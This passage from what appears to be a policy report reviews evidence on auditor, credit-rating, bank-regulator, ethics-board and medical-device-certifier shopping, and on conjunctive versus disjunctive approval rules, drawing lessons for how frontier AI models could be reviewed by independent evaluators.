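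Such disclosure makes shopping more expensive, since an earlier study that Lennox cites found that share prices fell when companies reported a change of auditor after a disagreement. Lennox therefore expected less shopping in the United States, and earlier American studies seemed to agree. But the same method found shopping in both countries, so disclosure had not stopped it. Lennox did not measure how much disclosure reduced shopping, and Britain and the United States differed in too many ways for a simple comparison to show this.

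The rules also alert investors to shopping only when a company dismisses a strict auditor, not when it keeps a lenient one. A rule that made AI developers disclose every evaluator they dismiss would have the same gap. It would still be useful, since Lennox's analysis relied on a public record of dismissals and their timing.

Audit committees, made up of company directors, are meant to provide another check. They approved 37 of the 98 dismissals in Lennox's shopping group, compared with 379 of the 586 other dismissals. Committees met about as often in both groups, so Lennox attributed the difference to disapproval rather than inactivity. Independent members were also more likely to leave a committee that had disapproved of shopping.

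The companies dismissed those auditors anyway. Lennox had no record of dismissals that committees prevented, so the data cannot show how effective committees were overall, but they do show that disapproval without a veto often failed to prevent a dismissal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later made independent audit committees directly responsible for appointing auditors. Choi and colleagues still found shopping after the Act, and suggested that managers might influence who sits on the committee.

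### Credit ratings: selection or inflation?

A company normally has one auditor, but a bond issuer can obtain several ratings, so researchers can compare securities with different numbers of approvals. Multiple ratings also help researchers distinguish selection, where issuers publish only the ratings they like, from inflation by the agencies themselves. Three studies had different findings.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined Fitch's growth into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which had long dominated the industry. As competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also tracked investors' required yields less closely and became worse at predicting default.

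Selection is an unlikely explanation, because issuers usually bought ratings from both older agencies anyway. In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found that virtually all bonds in their 2002 to 2007 sample had ratings from both. Becker and Milbourn's results are therefore among the better evidence for a race to the bottom, but they show only a correlation, and something else could have weakened the ratings while Fitch was growing.

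Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, studied structured securities, which pool loans or bonds and divide the income into tranches, some of which bear losses before others. They found that agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches with only one rating, especially those rated only by S&P, as one would expect if issuers had published only the best rating they received.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are structured securities backed by debt. Investors paid more for AAA tranches, the top grade, if both Moody's and S&P had rated them. Yet these tranches defaulted more often than AAA tranches rated by only one of the two. Each agency also raised its ratings above what its own model supported when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. Later downgrades reflected these adjustments,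 which suggests that the adjustments were not based on better information.

| Study | What it compared | What it found | Main problem it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Milbourn | Moody's and S&P ratings as Fitch grew | Ratings rose and became less accurate | Inflation under competition |
| Benmelech and Dlugosz | Tranches with one rating and with several | More downgrades with one rating | Selection |
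| Griffin and colleagues | AAA CDO tranches rated by one agency and by both | More defaults with both | Inflation to match a competitor |

The results for structured securities are less contradictory than they look. Griffin and colleagues studied defaults, and only among AAA tranches of CDOs, whereas Benmelech and Dlugosz studied downgrades, which the agencies decide themselves. Issuers could have shopped for ratings on some securities while agencies inflated the ratings of others. But more than 80% of the tranches in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data had two or three ratings, so hiding bad ratings can explain only part of the crisis. Inflation is the more convincing explanation for the AAA tranches of CDOs.

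Insisting on two top ratings did not protect investors. Issuers may have sought a second rating because a deal was large or hard to sell, so the rating itself did not necessarily make the tranches riskier. But the result shows how conjunctive approval can fail if reviewers compete for the same clients. Suppose one reviewer passes 5% of dangerous AI models and another passes 30%. If they judge independently and both must approve, 1.5% of dangerous models get through, but this rises to 9% if the stricter reviewer lowers its standard to match the other's.

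Shared error made the ratings even less reliable. Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that a main cause of the disaster was overreliance on statistical models that did not account for many borrowers defaulting together in an economic downturn.

### The lower of two ratings and the middle of three

Rules that restrict investors to safer bonds need a way to combine ratings that disagree. A common rule uses the lower rating if a bond has two and the middle rating if it has three. A bond with two ratings therefore qualifies as "investment grade", the safer of two broad categories, only if both agencies place it there, which makes the rule conjunctive. If the issuer buys a third rating, the bond needs only two of the three agencies to agree that it is investment grade.

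Buying a third rating can never lower the rating that counts. If Fitch rates a bond below both Moody's and S&P, the middle rating is the lower of those two. If Fitch's rating is higher than the lower one, the result improves. The third rating is most valuable when Moody's and S&P put a bond on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, because Fitch then decides which side the bond falls on.

The counting rule therefore determines which issuers have a reason to pay for another rating. The table shows how a third rating could affect whether a bond qualifies.

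| First two ratings | If all ratings must qualify | If one is enough | Lower of two, middle of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualify | Can only do harm | No effect | No effect |
| One qualifies, one does not | No effect | No effect | Decides the outcome |
| Neither qualifies | No effect | Can rescue the bond | No effect |

Under a purely conjunctive rule, no issuer would buy an optional third rating to meet the requirement. Under a disjunctive rule, only issuers that two agencies had already turned down would buy one. Under the mixed rule, the buyers are issuers of borderline bonds, for which another opinion is most likely to be useful.

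Between 40% and 60% of the bonds in Bongaerts and colleagues' sample also had a rating from Fitch. Issuers might have bought it to give investors more information, to find a more favourable opinion, or to satisfy regulations. In their 2012 paper, they tested these explanations by examining which bonds had a third rating, whether it helped to predict default, and how the bonds' yields changed. The evidence supported only the regulatory explanation, and the additional ratings did not seem to add significant information about credit quality.

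This finding is a reason not to treat a tiebreaking review as a more thorough one. A third rating could move a bond into a safer legal category while giving investors little new information. But two experienced agencies had already rated these bonds, using a long record of past defaults. A third review of a frontier AI model might reveal more, especially if it used different tests.

The mixed rule could still work for AI. Suppose reviewers each approve 10% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, and err independently. If two reviewers must both approve, 1% of dangerous models and 64% of safe ones get through. Adding a third reviewer whenever the two disagree raises these figures to 2.8% and 89.6%, the same as under an ordinary 2-of-3 rule, but only 18% of dangerous models and 32% of safe ones need the extra review. If the developer picks a third reviewer who approves 30% of dangerous models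 and 90% of safe ones, approvals of dangerous models rise to 6.4%, while approvals of safe ones rise only to 92.8%. A public body should therefore assign the third reviewer.

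## Evidence on choice among regulators and jurisdictions

Companies can sometimes choose their public regulator as well as their auditor. An American bank does so when it picks a charter, the licence under which it operates. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to one federal agency. That agency is the Federal Reserve (the Fed) if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Approval is disjunctive across charters because a bank needs only one charter, even though a state-chartered bank has two supervisors. A bank that wants to change charters needs the new authority's consent but not the old one's.

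### Federal and state examiners at the same banks

Supervisors examine each bank and rate it from 1 (soundest) to 5 on the CAMELS scale, which is named after the six things it covers, such as capital and management. A bad rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and lead to orders to change how it operates. Comparing two agencies' average ratings would not show which is stricter, because banks choose their charters, and safer banks may prefer one agency.

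Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* by using a fixed rotation of examiners. A 1994 law aimed to spare state-chartered banks from duplicate examinations, and federal and state examiners began taking turns at most of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule did not depend on a bank's condition, so they could compare the ratings each bank received from federal and state examiners between 1996 and 2010. They studied banks with a previous rating of 1 or 2, since weaker banks were not eligible.

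| Banks in the rotation | Share of downgrades by federal examiners | Share of upgrades by federal examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Fed members (Fed and state) | 73% | 35% |
| Non-members (FDIC and state) | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

The gap was widest for the rating of management, where examiners have the most discretion. State examiners also tended to reverse federal downgrades, so the average rating rose and fell as the two regulators alternated. During federal turns, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned less, but their lending did not slow. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. If banks were preparing for the stricter examiner, the true gap in strictness is larger than the measured one.

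State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap between state and federal examiners by about half. States that spent more on training were closer to the federal standard. The study found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting a job at a bank, since the more lenient states had fewer examiners who later moved into finance. An honest regulator can therefore be lenient because it cares about local jobs or lacks skilled staff. A government that hosts a large AI developer could be lenient for similar reasons.

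States with a larger gap also had more bank failures. Among individual banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap was associated with a 40% higher chance of later severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, because lenient regulators were not assigned to states at random.

Comparing state-chartered banks before and after the rotation began comes closer to comparing approval rules. Before it began, both supervisors oversaw a bank at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the stricter one's view prevailed, as it would under conjunctive approval. After the change, the state-chartered banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar national banks and thrifts (savings institutions that mainly lend for housing). These banks also held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. However, the rotation also halved the number of federal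 examinations, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of losing a second opinion from that of less frequent visits by the stricter supervisor.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis. Some banks happened to have a federal examiner early in the crisis. Supervisors were soon so stretched that they concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so an early strict examination led to closer scrutiny for years. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, in a sample where 3.4% failed. Banks under scrutiny also closed about a year sooner, and their failures cost the deposit insurance fund less, by about 9% of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of 23%. But these banks lent less, even in loan categories with lower default rates.

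One of the two studies links bank failures to lenient supervision and the other to strict supervision, probably because supervisors usually decide when a bank closes. A lenient supervisor may let losses grow until the bank cannot be saved, while a strict one closes weak banks that others would have kept open. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of a supervisor's errors, just as the number of blocked AI models would be a poor measure of an AI overseer's errors.

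### What happens when banks switch

Banks in the rotation could not choose which supervisor examined them, so the results show that supervisors differ but not that banks exploit the difference. To test whether banks do, researchers have studied banks that switch supervisors.

Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, counted 2,298 switches between 1977 and 2003, involving more than one in ten banks. About a third followed mergers, which Rosen left out of the main analysis. Switches before 1992 had little effect on banks' returns. After later switches, the return on assets rose by about 0.2 percentage points within five years, a large gain relative to the pre-switch average of 0.9%. Banks also relied more on borrowed money after switching, but they did not fail more often. Their accounts at the time of the switch implied that 1.82% would fail within five years, and 1.46% did,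 a difference that could be due to chance. Rosen concluded that the evidence fitted beneficial competition better than a race to the bottom.

Switching regulators can help for legitimate reasons. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found evidence that switching lets banks escape examiners who want a "quiet life" and minimise their own effort. Regulators may also refuse too much because they take the blame for failures but get little credit for allowing a useful new product. Disjunctive approval can correct such false refusals.

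Still, Rosen's test of harm is weakest for the period when banks gained most. Only 0.17% of the banks that switched between 1992 and 2001 failed within five years, which amounts to one or two banks. The failure records ended in 2004, before the crisis could expose any extra risks banks had taken during the boom.

*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) examines whether a new regulator rates a bank more favourably. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about two thirds of those that switched to a state charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with one third of those that stayed. For state banks, the figures were one half for those that switched to a national charter and one third for those that stayed. Regulators are supposed to turn away most applicants with such ratings and leave the ratings of those they accept unchanged, so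 upgrades after a switch should have been rare.

This comparison could mislead if new regulators accepted only banks that were already recovering. Rezende therefore used the fees that charter authorities charge. These fees vary with a bank's size, sometimes jumping at thresholds, and a bank may switch to save money whatever rating it expects. Rezende calculated what each bank would pay if fees depended only on size, and used the result to isolate switches unrelated to ratings. By this estimate, switching raised the chance of a good rating to almost 100%. That figure is too extreme to take literally, but ratings improved whichever way banks switched. If the cause were one side being more lenient, banks moving to the stricter side should have done worse. The pattern fits regulators that treat newcomers gently to attract them.

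Rezende also found that switchers failed more often than other banks with the same rating. This is compatible with Rosen's result, because switching may inflate a bank's rating without making the bank more likely to fail.

Regulators have a financial incentive to attract banks. According to Rosen, when Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

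### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Critics of regulator choice point above all to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency that supervised thrifts before 2008. *OTS Approves Countrywide's Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (Inside Mortgage Finance, March 2007) reported that the mortgage lender Countrywide was moving its bank to the agency. The official inquiry into the financial crisis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, attributed the move to the OCC's closer scrutiny of property appraisals and the Fed's dislike of a type of adjustable-rate mortgage.

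Washington Mutual, with $300 billion in assets, was the largest institution the OTS supervised. According to a statement at a U.S. Senate hearing, the bank's fees made up 12% to 15% of the agency's budget. It collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) found that OTS examiners had repeatedly noticed the bank's weak lending standards and poor controls. Yet they rated it satisfactory until 2008 and never took formal enforcement action.

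Washington Mutual had a second overseer, the FDIC, which insured its deposits and had seen the growing risk. But an agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to ask the OTS for access, and to show that the risk was high before it could collect the information needed to show this. The OTS resisted. The FDIC could have taken enforcement action by itself but decided against it because the procedure was cumbersome. It also had to base insurance premiums largely on OTS ratings, so errors in those ratings carried over into the premiums. The OTS finally accepted the FDIC's lower rating seven days before the collapse. A second overseer adds little protection if it depends on the first for its evidence and can't easily block what the first allows.

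In a report summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011), Senate staff accused the Office of Thrift Supervision of having long promoted the interests of the firms it regulated. Congress had by then voted to abolish the agency and made it harder for banks to switch regulators.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were at the centre of the crisis and could not choose their regulators. Neither could Northern Rock in Britain, which had a single bank supervisor. These cases refute the idea that regulator choice caused the whole crisis, but they do not show that choice was harmless at Countrywide or Washington Mutual. The inspectors' record of what examiners saw and failed to do at Washington Mutual is unusually detailed, but it covers only one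 failure and does not show how the bank would have fared under the OCC.

### Delaware and the price of bad law

The best-known argument about a race to the bottom concerns American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it operates, and other states accept that the chosen state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Most large listed companies have chosen Delaware, which earns a large share of its revenue from incorporation.

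In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of attracting companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Managers propose where to incorporate, so a state that wants incorporation fees has a reason to please them. Cary called for minimum federal standards.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that this overlooked investors. If Delaware's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would pay more to raise money and would be easier targets for takeovers, in which managers often lose their jobs. Managers would therefore want laws that investors liked. Roberta Romano developed the argument in *Law as a Product* (1985), which found that share prices tended to rise when companies announced a move to a new state. Romano also stressed that Delaware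 offers specialist judges and a large body of past decisions, which make disputes more predictable. The state depends on incorporation fees, which gives it a reason to keep its law stable.

Later evidence does not settle the matter. Robert Daines reported in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found this advantage only among small companies, and not after 1996. Share prices at the time of a move are also hard to interpret, because companies often move as part of a merger or other plan that investors would welcome anyway.

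Evidence on takeover law gives Cary more support. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2003 that states with more laws protecting managers from hostile takeovers were better at keeping local companies. Winter's argument should be weakest here, since such laws weaken the takeover threat that is supposed to discipline managers. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar questioned whether there was a race at all, arguing in 2002 that most states other than Delaware made little effort to attract companies.

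A Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, and Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move the company's legal incorporation from Delaware to Texas. In March 2025, Delaware passed a law that made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner. Critics said the state was giving in to companies that threatened to leave, while supporters said the law corrected court decisions that had gone too far.

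Winter's reply works only where the people harmed by a lenient law can penalize the company for it, as shareholders do by paying less for its shares. Bystanders harmed by an AI model have no such way to penalize its developer for choosing a lenient regulator.

### One crypto licence for the whole European Union

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied to crypto exchanges and similar firms since the end of 2024. A firm needs authorisation from only one member state's regulator and can then serve customers in all 27, which is known as passporting. The rules are the same in every member state, but national regulators decide whether a firm meets them. Approval is therefore disjunctive across the regulators, as it is across American bank charters.

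Malta licensed several large firms early, and other regulators wondered how carefully it had checked those firms. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, published a review of one Maltese authorisation in July 2025. It found that Malta's regulator had adequate staff and good knowledge of the industry, but should have examined the firm more thoroughly. Some important issues were still unresolved when it granted the licence.

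ESMA's review is good evidence about that decision but weak evidence about Malta's standards in general, because ESMA did not put the same application to other regulators or examine a sample of their licences in the same depth. A regulator in a new field could also hurry its review of an application because it is inexperienced or wants to be first, without intending to lower standards. But under passporting, one hurried review is enough to expose customers in every member state.

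In September 2025, the French, Italian and Austrian regulators said that national authorities were applying the rules very differently and called for ESMA to supervise the most important crypto firms directly. The head of the French regulator would not rule out trying to block firms licensed elsewhere. If France could do so freely, a firm would need French approval to serve French customers, and passporting would lose much of its purpose. Malta's regulator opposed central supervision, arguing that it would add bureaucracy.

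The European Commission sided with the critics in December 2025 and proposed giving ESMA supervision of all crypto-asset service providers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change, and national licensing continues until a new law takes effect. Central supervision would stop firms from choosing among national regulators. But a firm that ESMA mistakenly refused would have no other regulator to apply to, and a mistaken approval by ESMA would apply across the Union, as one by Malta's regulator does now.

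### When the strictest jurisdiction sets the standard

Competition between jurisdictions can also raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's rules on car emissions. California had strict rules before the federal government did. Federal law let it keep setting its own, with permission, and let other states copy them. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cars that met its rules. National standards later moved towards California's.

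Vogel argued that firms that have already paid to meet a strict standard may start to support it elsewhere, because it puts their less prepared rivals at a disadvantage. German carmakers, for example, already made cleaner cars for the American market, so strict European rules threatened them less than their French and Italian competitors. When firms support strict rules for this reason, free trade spreads the strict standard instead of causing a race to the bottom.

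Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. Bradford gives five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules spread through the market alone. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers, rather than something mobile, such as capital. Finally, firms must find it impractical or too expensive to follow different standards in different places.

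The last condition matters because a firm can obey a strict rule in one market and ignore it in the rest. Suppose a firm earns $30 million a year in the strict market. Complying there costs $5 million, applying the same standard in its other markets would cost another $8 million, and maintaining two versions of the product would cost $12 million. The firm will stay in the strict market and use one standard everywhere. If a second version cost only $2 million, the firm would comply in the strict market alone. If the firm earned only $4 million a year in the strict market, it would leave.

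Approval by the strict jurisdiction is conjunctive in practice only when the firm can neither give up that market nor serve it separately. Mergers are the clearest example. American authorities cleared General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, but the European Commission prohibited it. The companies could not merge only outside Europe, so they abandoned the deal.

Data protection has produced both outcomes. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary. Those contracts would have brought them under the European law. The law met the first four conditions for both companies, but Facebook found it worthwhile to treat users outside Europe differently.

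The California and Brussels effects are therefore consistent with the evidence on banks, Delaware and crypto licences, where the stricter authorities had largely given up the power to keep out firms that others had approved. California can stop dealers from selling new cars that break its emissions rules, but it generally has to accept a company's choice of Delaware law. France has a large market, but passporting prevents it from threatening to shut firms out. Even California's power over cars depends on federal permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling several of the state's waivers, and California sued. Congress could similarly override state AI laws.

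AI developers can already release a model in some jurisdictions and withhold it from others. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models from the European Union because of regulatory uncertainty, while releasing them elsewhere. This is easier for a service that checks users' locations than for a model whose weights anyone can download and copy. Withholding a model may also fail to protect people in the strict jurisdiction, because criminals could use a model released elsewhere to attack them.

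Restricting market access also works more naturally for controlling products than for controlling how firms make them, a distinction Vogel draws for environmental rules. A country can refuse to admit a polluting car more easily than it can reduce pollution from the foreign factory that built it. For AI, training a model and using it inside the company correspond to the making of the car. A strict jurisdiction could make access to its customers conditional on how a developer trains its models, but this would do little to deter a developer that planned to keep its most dangerous model to itself.

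## Case records from ethics boards, device certifiers and NASA

Medical research has used both approval rules. Most studies on people need approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. A company testing a product at private clinics can usually hire a commercial board, and approval from any one board is enough. But until recently, a study at 40 university hospitals often needed approval from 40 boards.

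### A fictitious device and three ethics boards

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, invented a medical device company to find out how easily it could get permission to experiment on people. BioWorld reported that Bart Stupak, the congressman leading the inquiry, wanted to know whether researchers were "IRB shopping", or choosing ethics boards for their speed and price.

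*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes a test in which investigators looked for commercial ethics boards with light paperwork and sent three of them a vague study plan for a medical device, a fake CV and a forged medical licence. The device would supposedly help women heal after surgery, and it resembled products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives as examples of significant risk.

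Two boards asked for material that the investigators lacked the expertise to fake, such as the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan. An employee of one later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board voted unanimously to approve the study after asking for simpler language in the consent form. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe".

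A device this risky would normally need the FDA's permission for a trial as well as an ethics board's approval. The investigators told the third board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board did not check the FDA's public database and took the supposed clearance as a reason not to do its own risk assessment, so the lie about the FDA's review also weakened the board's. None of the three boards questioned the fake CV or licence, so even unanimous approval would have been poor evidence that the researcher was genuine.

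ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the third board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. According to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*, the FDA sent Coast a warning letter listing five serious violations. Coast stopped approving new studies and recruiting patients for existing ones, and soon announced that it was closing.

Coast admitted that it had relied too much on its members' credentials, but its chief executive also told Congress that the test was illegal and harmful (*Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2009). Few real applicants forge their documents, so the test was harsher than an ordinary review. But the other two boards also received forged documents and found enough wrong with the study to reject it.

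GAO's test shows that shopping for a lenient board could succeed, but not that real researchers do it. One approval from three boards also doesn't establish that a third of commercial boards are lenient. GAO chose boards with light paperwork, and even if it had picked three at random, one approval would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

GAO also invented an ethics board and advertised its "Fast Approval!". One real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. These companies may have wanted speed more than leniency. The investigators registered the board with the Department of Health and Human Services, where three employees handled about 600 registrations and related applications a month and did not check whether the information was true. Kutz pointed out that the fake board could have approved the fake device. A system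 that requires only one approval therefore needs a check on who is allowed to give it.

### Whether to disclose earlier refusals

When GAO contacted one of the boards that had rejected the study, someone there asked whether another board had approved it. Boards had no routine way of finding out. In 1998 the health department's inspector general recommended requiring researchers to tell a board about earlier reviews. The FDA invited comments on such a rule in 2002 but dropped the idea in 2006, after many respondents said that shopping for a willing board did not happen or was not a big enough problem to justify a rule. This argument was weak because nobody could tell how common shopping was without a record of refusals.

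A better objection is that a second board might defer to the first, much as nurses who already know a colleague's answer check it poorly. The second board could avoid this by reaching a provisional verdict before reading the first board's reasons. Opponents also argued that a refusal may reflect local circumstances, such as a hospital's lack of suitable staff. That is a reason to disclose the grounds along with the refusal.

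Companies could easily avoid a rule that required them to disclose only final refusals. GAO's investigators withdrew their plan from both boards that criticized it before either could review it further, and a real company could do the same after the first hostile comments. A company that applied to several boards at once might also get an approval before it had any refusal to disclose.

### When every site's board must approve

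In 2006 Green, Lowery and colleagues described trying to get approval for a low-risk observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for a quick review. Ten sites gave it one, 31 required a full review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky.

Approval took a median of 286 days, with a range of 52 to 798. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process. About three quarters of the sites returned the application at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form, and only 12% asked for any change to procedure or substance. Twelve sites requested changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. So 43 reviews did not mean that 43 boards had examined the study's substance carefully.

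Each board could block the study only at its own site, so the one rejection excluded only one clinic. A stricter conjunctive rule, under which no site could start until every board had approved, would have stopped the whole study. If each board independently had a 1 in 43 chance of refusing a harmless study, all 43 would approve it only 36% of the time. Even without a refusal, every site would have had to wait for the slowest board.

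Green and colleagues described delays to their own almost harmless study. Their record is good evidence that multiple reviews can produce false refusals and wasted work, but it does not show how often an additional board catches a danger the others missed.

The United States has since moved towards using a single board for each multi-site study. The National Institutes of Health has required this for most of the multi-site studies it funds since January 2018, and a similar rule has covered most other federally funded research at several American sites since January 2020. The lead institution can propose the board, but the funding agency must approve it. The reform replaced many vetoes with one and gave researchers some influence over which board holds it.

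An evaluation from before the mandate suggests that a central board saves time but not necessarily money. In 2010 Wagner and colleagues compared cancer research sites that used the National Cancer Institute's central board with sites that relied on local ones. Reviews at sites using the central board were about 34 days faster, took six fewer hours of staff time and cost $717 less. But the central board cost $161,000 a month to run, about $55,000 more than the sites saved. Sites had chosen whether to join, so differences between them may explain part of the time saved. Wagner and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reviews because there was no agreed way to measure it.

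There is less evidence on the mandate itself. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, a 2023 article by researchers and administrators, described institutions still struggling to divide the work between the reviewing board and local offices. Commercial boards have meanwhile been merging, and GAO's 2023 report *Institutional Review Boards* traces the mergers that formed Advarra, one of the largest. GAO found that commercial boards reviewed about half of new-drug research by 2021, up from a quarter in 2012. It urged the government to find ways to measure how well boards protect participants. Without such a measure, nobody can tell whether replacing many boards with one has led to more false approvals.

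### One certificate for the whole European market

A company that wants to sell a medium- or high-risk medical device in the European Union needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority to check products. In *Despite recent scandals, implantable devices will not have to undergo clinical studies*, Cohen (2012) counted more than 70 notified bodies, mostly private, and noted that a certificate from any one of them allowed a device to be used all over Europe. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies for some AI systems.

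The best-known failure of this system involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* (Gandjour, 2026) recounts that PIP used industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. This made the implants more likely to rupture and affected hundreds of thousands of women. PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, announced its inspections in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

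PIP deceived its certifier, so the case provides little evidence about shopping among certifiers. Requiring approval from a second notified body would probably not have exposed the fraud if that body also announced its visits. A different kind of inspection might have done better. In 2000, an FDA inspector reported serious manufacturing failings at a PIP plant that made saline implants for the American market.

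In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested more directly how notified bodies compete for customers. They invented a hip implant modelled on one that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010 for safety reasons. According to *Undercover action* (Godlee, 2012), they approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies. They eventually submitted the full application to one, which accepted the design and said it would approve the implant once it had seen the manufacturing documents and visited the factory.

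Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes provisional approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and a notified body whose fee depended on whether the device passed. Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* (2012) reported that a Slovak certifier's representative in Hong Kong boasted of never having had an application rejected. Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a website critical of the industry, reported that only four of the 14 bodies raised concerns about the type of implant.

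No notified body issued a certificate, and most of the 14 never reviewed a full application. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that SGS, one of the companies the reporters approached, said its technical review would have exposed the problems with an all-metal hip. That is plausible, since a salesperson's promise doesn't decide the result of a technical review. But the body that accepted the design had seen the full dossier, and a fee that depends on the result gives a certifier a direct reason to approve.

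Gandjour cites statistical evidence that the old European system let through riskier products. Hwang and colleagues found that devices approved first in the EU were 2.9 times as likely to face later safety alerts or recalls as those approved first in the United States. But the FDA also required stronger evidence that high-risk devices worked, so the difference may not come from the choice of certifier.

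### Stricter rules and longer queues

The European Commission tightened the supervision of notified bodies in 2013. The EU then adopted the Medical Device Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017), which has applied since May 2021. It bans notified bodies from advising manufacturers on devices they assess, according to *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*.

Manufacturers can still choose their notified body, but Article 53 forbids them to apply to two at once for the same assessment. It also requires them to declare any application that another body refused or that they withdrew before it decided. A notified body must tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application.

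Mesh Medical Device News Desk points out that parallel applications were already banned when the reporters offered their hip implant to several notified bodies at once. A ban achieves little if notified bodies cannot see one another's applications. The new law relies on a shared EU database to make them visible, but the part that covers notified bodies and certificates became compulsory only in May 2026. It is too early to tell whether disclosure reduces shopping.

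The effect on the number of certifiers is much clearer. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that closer scrutiny under the old law reduced the number of notified bodies from 75 to 58 over several years, and that only 11 had authorisation under the new law by February 2020. *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* reports 37 authorised bodies by January 2023, and a Commission proposal to revise the rules, published by the Council of the European Union, gives a figure of 51. The proposal says that the shortage created bottlenecks and that stricter requirements threatened the supply of critical devices, so the EU extended its deadlines.

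Gandjour gives industry figures showing that most certifications were delayed by 13 to 18 months. Manufacturers also withdrew products, and the share of devices affected ranged from 6% to 30% across surveys. Gandjour used these figures to model how many extra deaths the new law might cause in Germany by making devices unavailable.

| Modelled extra deaths in Germany | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
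| Each year, from permanent withdrawals | 163 | 535 | 1,589 |
| Once, from delayed certificates | 702 | 1,330 | 2,400 |

In the main scenario, better safety prevents between 225 and 1,875 deaths a year. Gandjour concludes that the law probably does more good than harm in the long run, with a 28% chance that deaths from withdrawals outweigh the gains.

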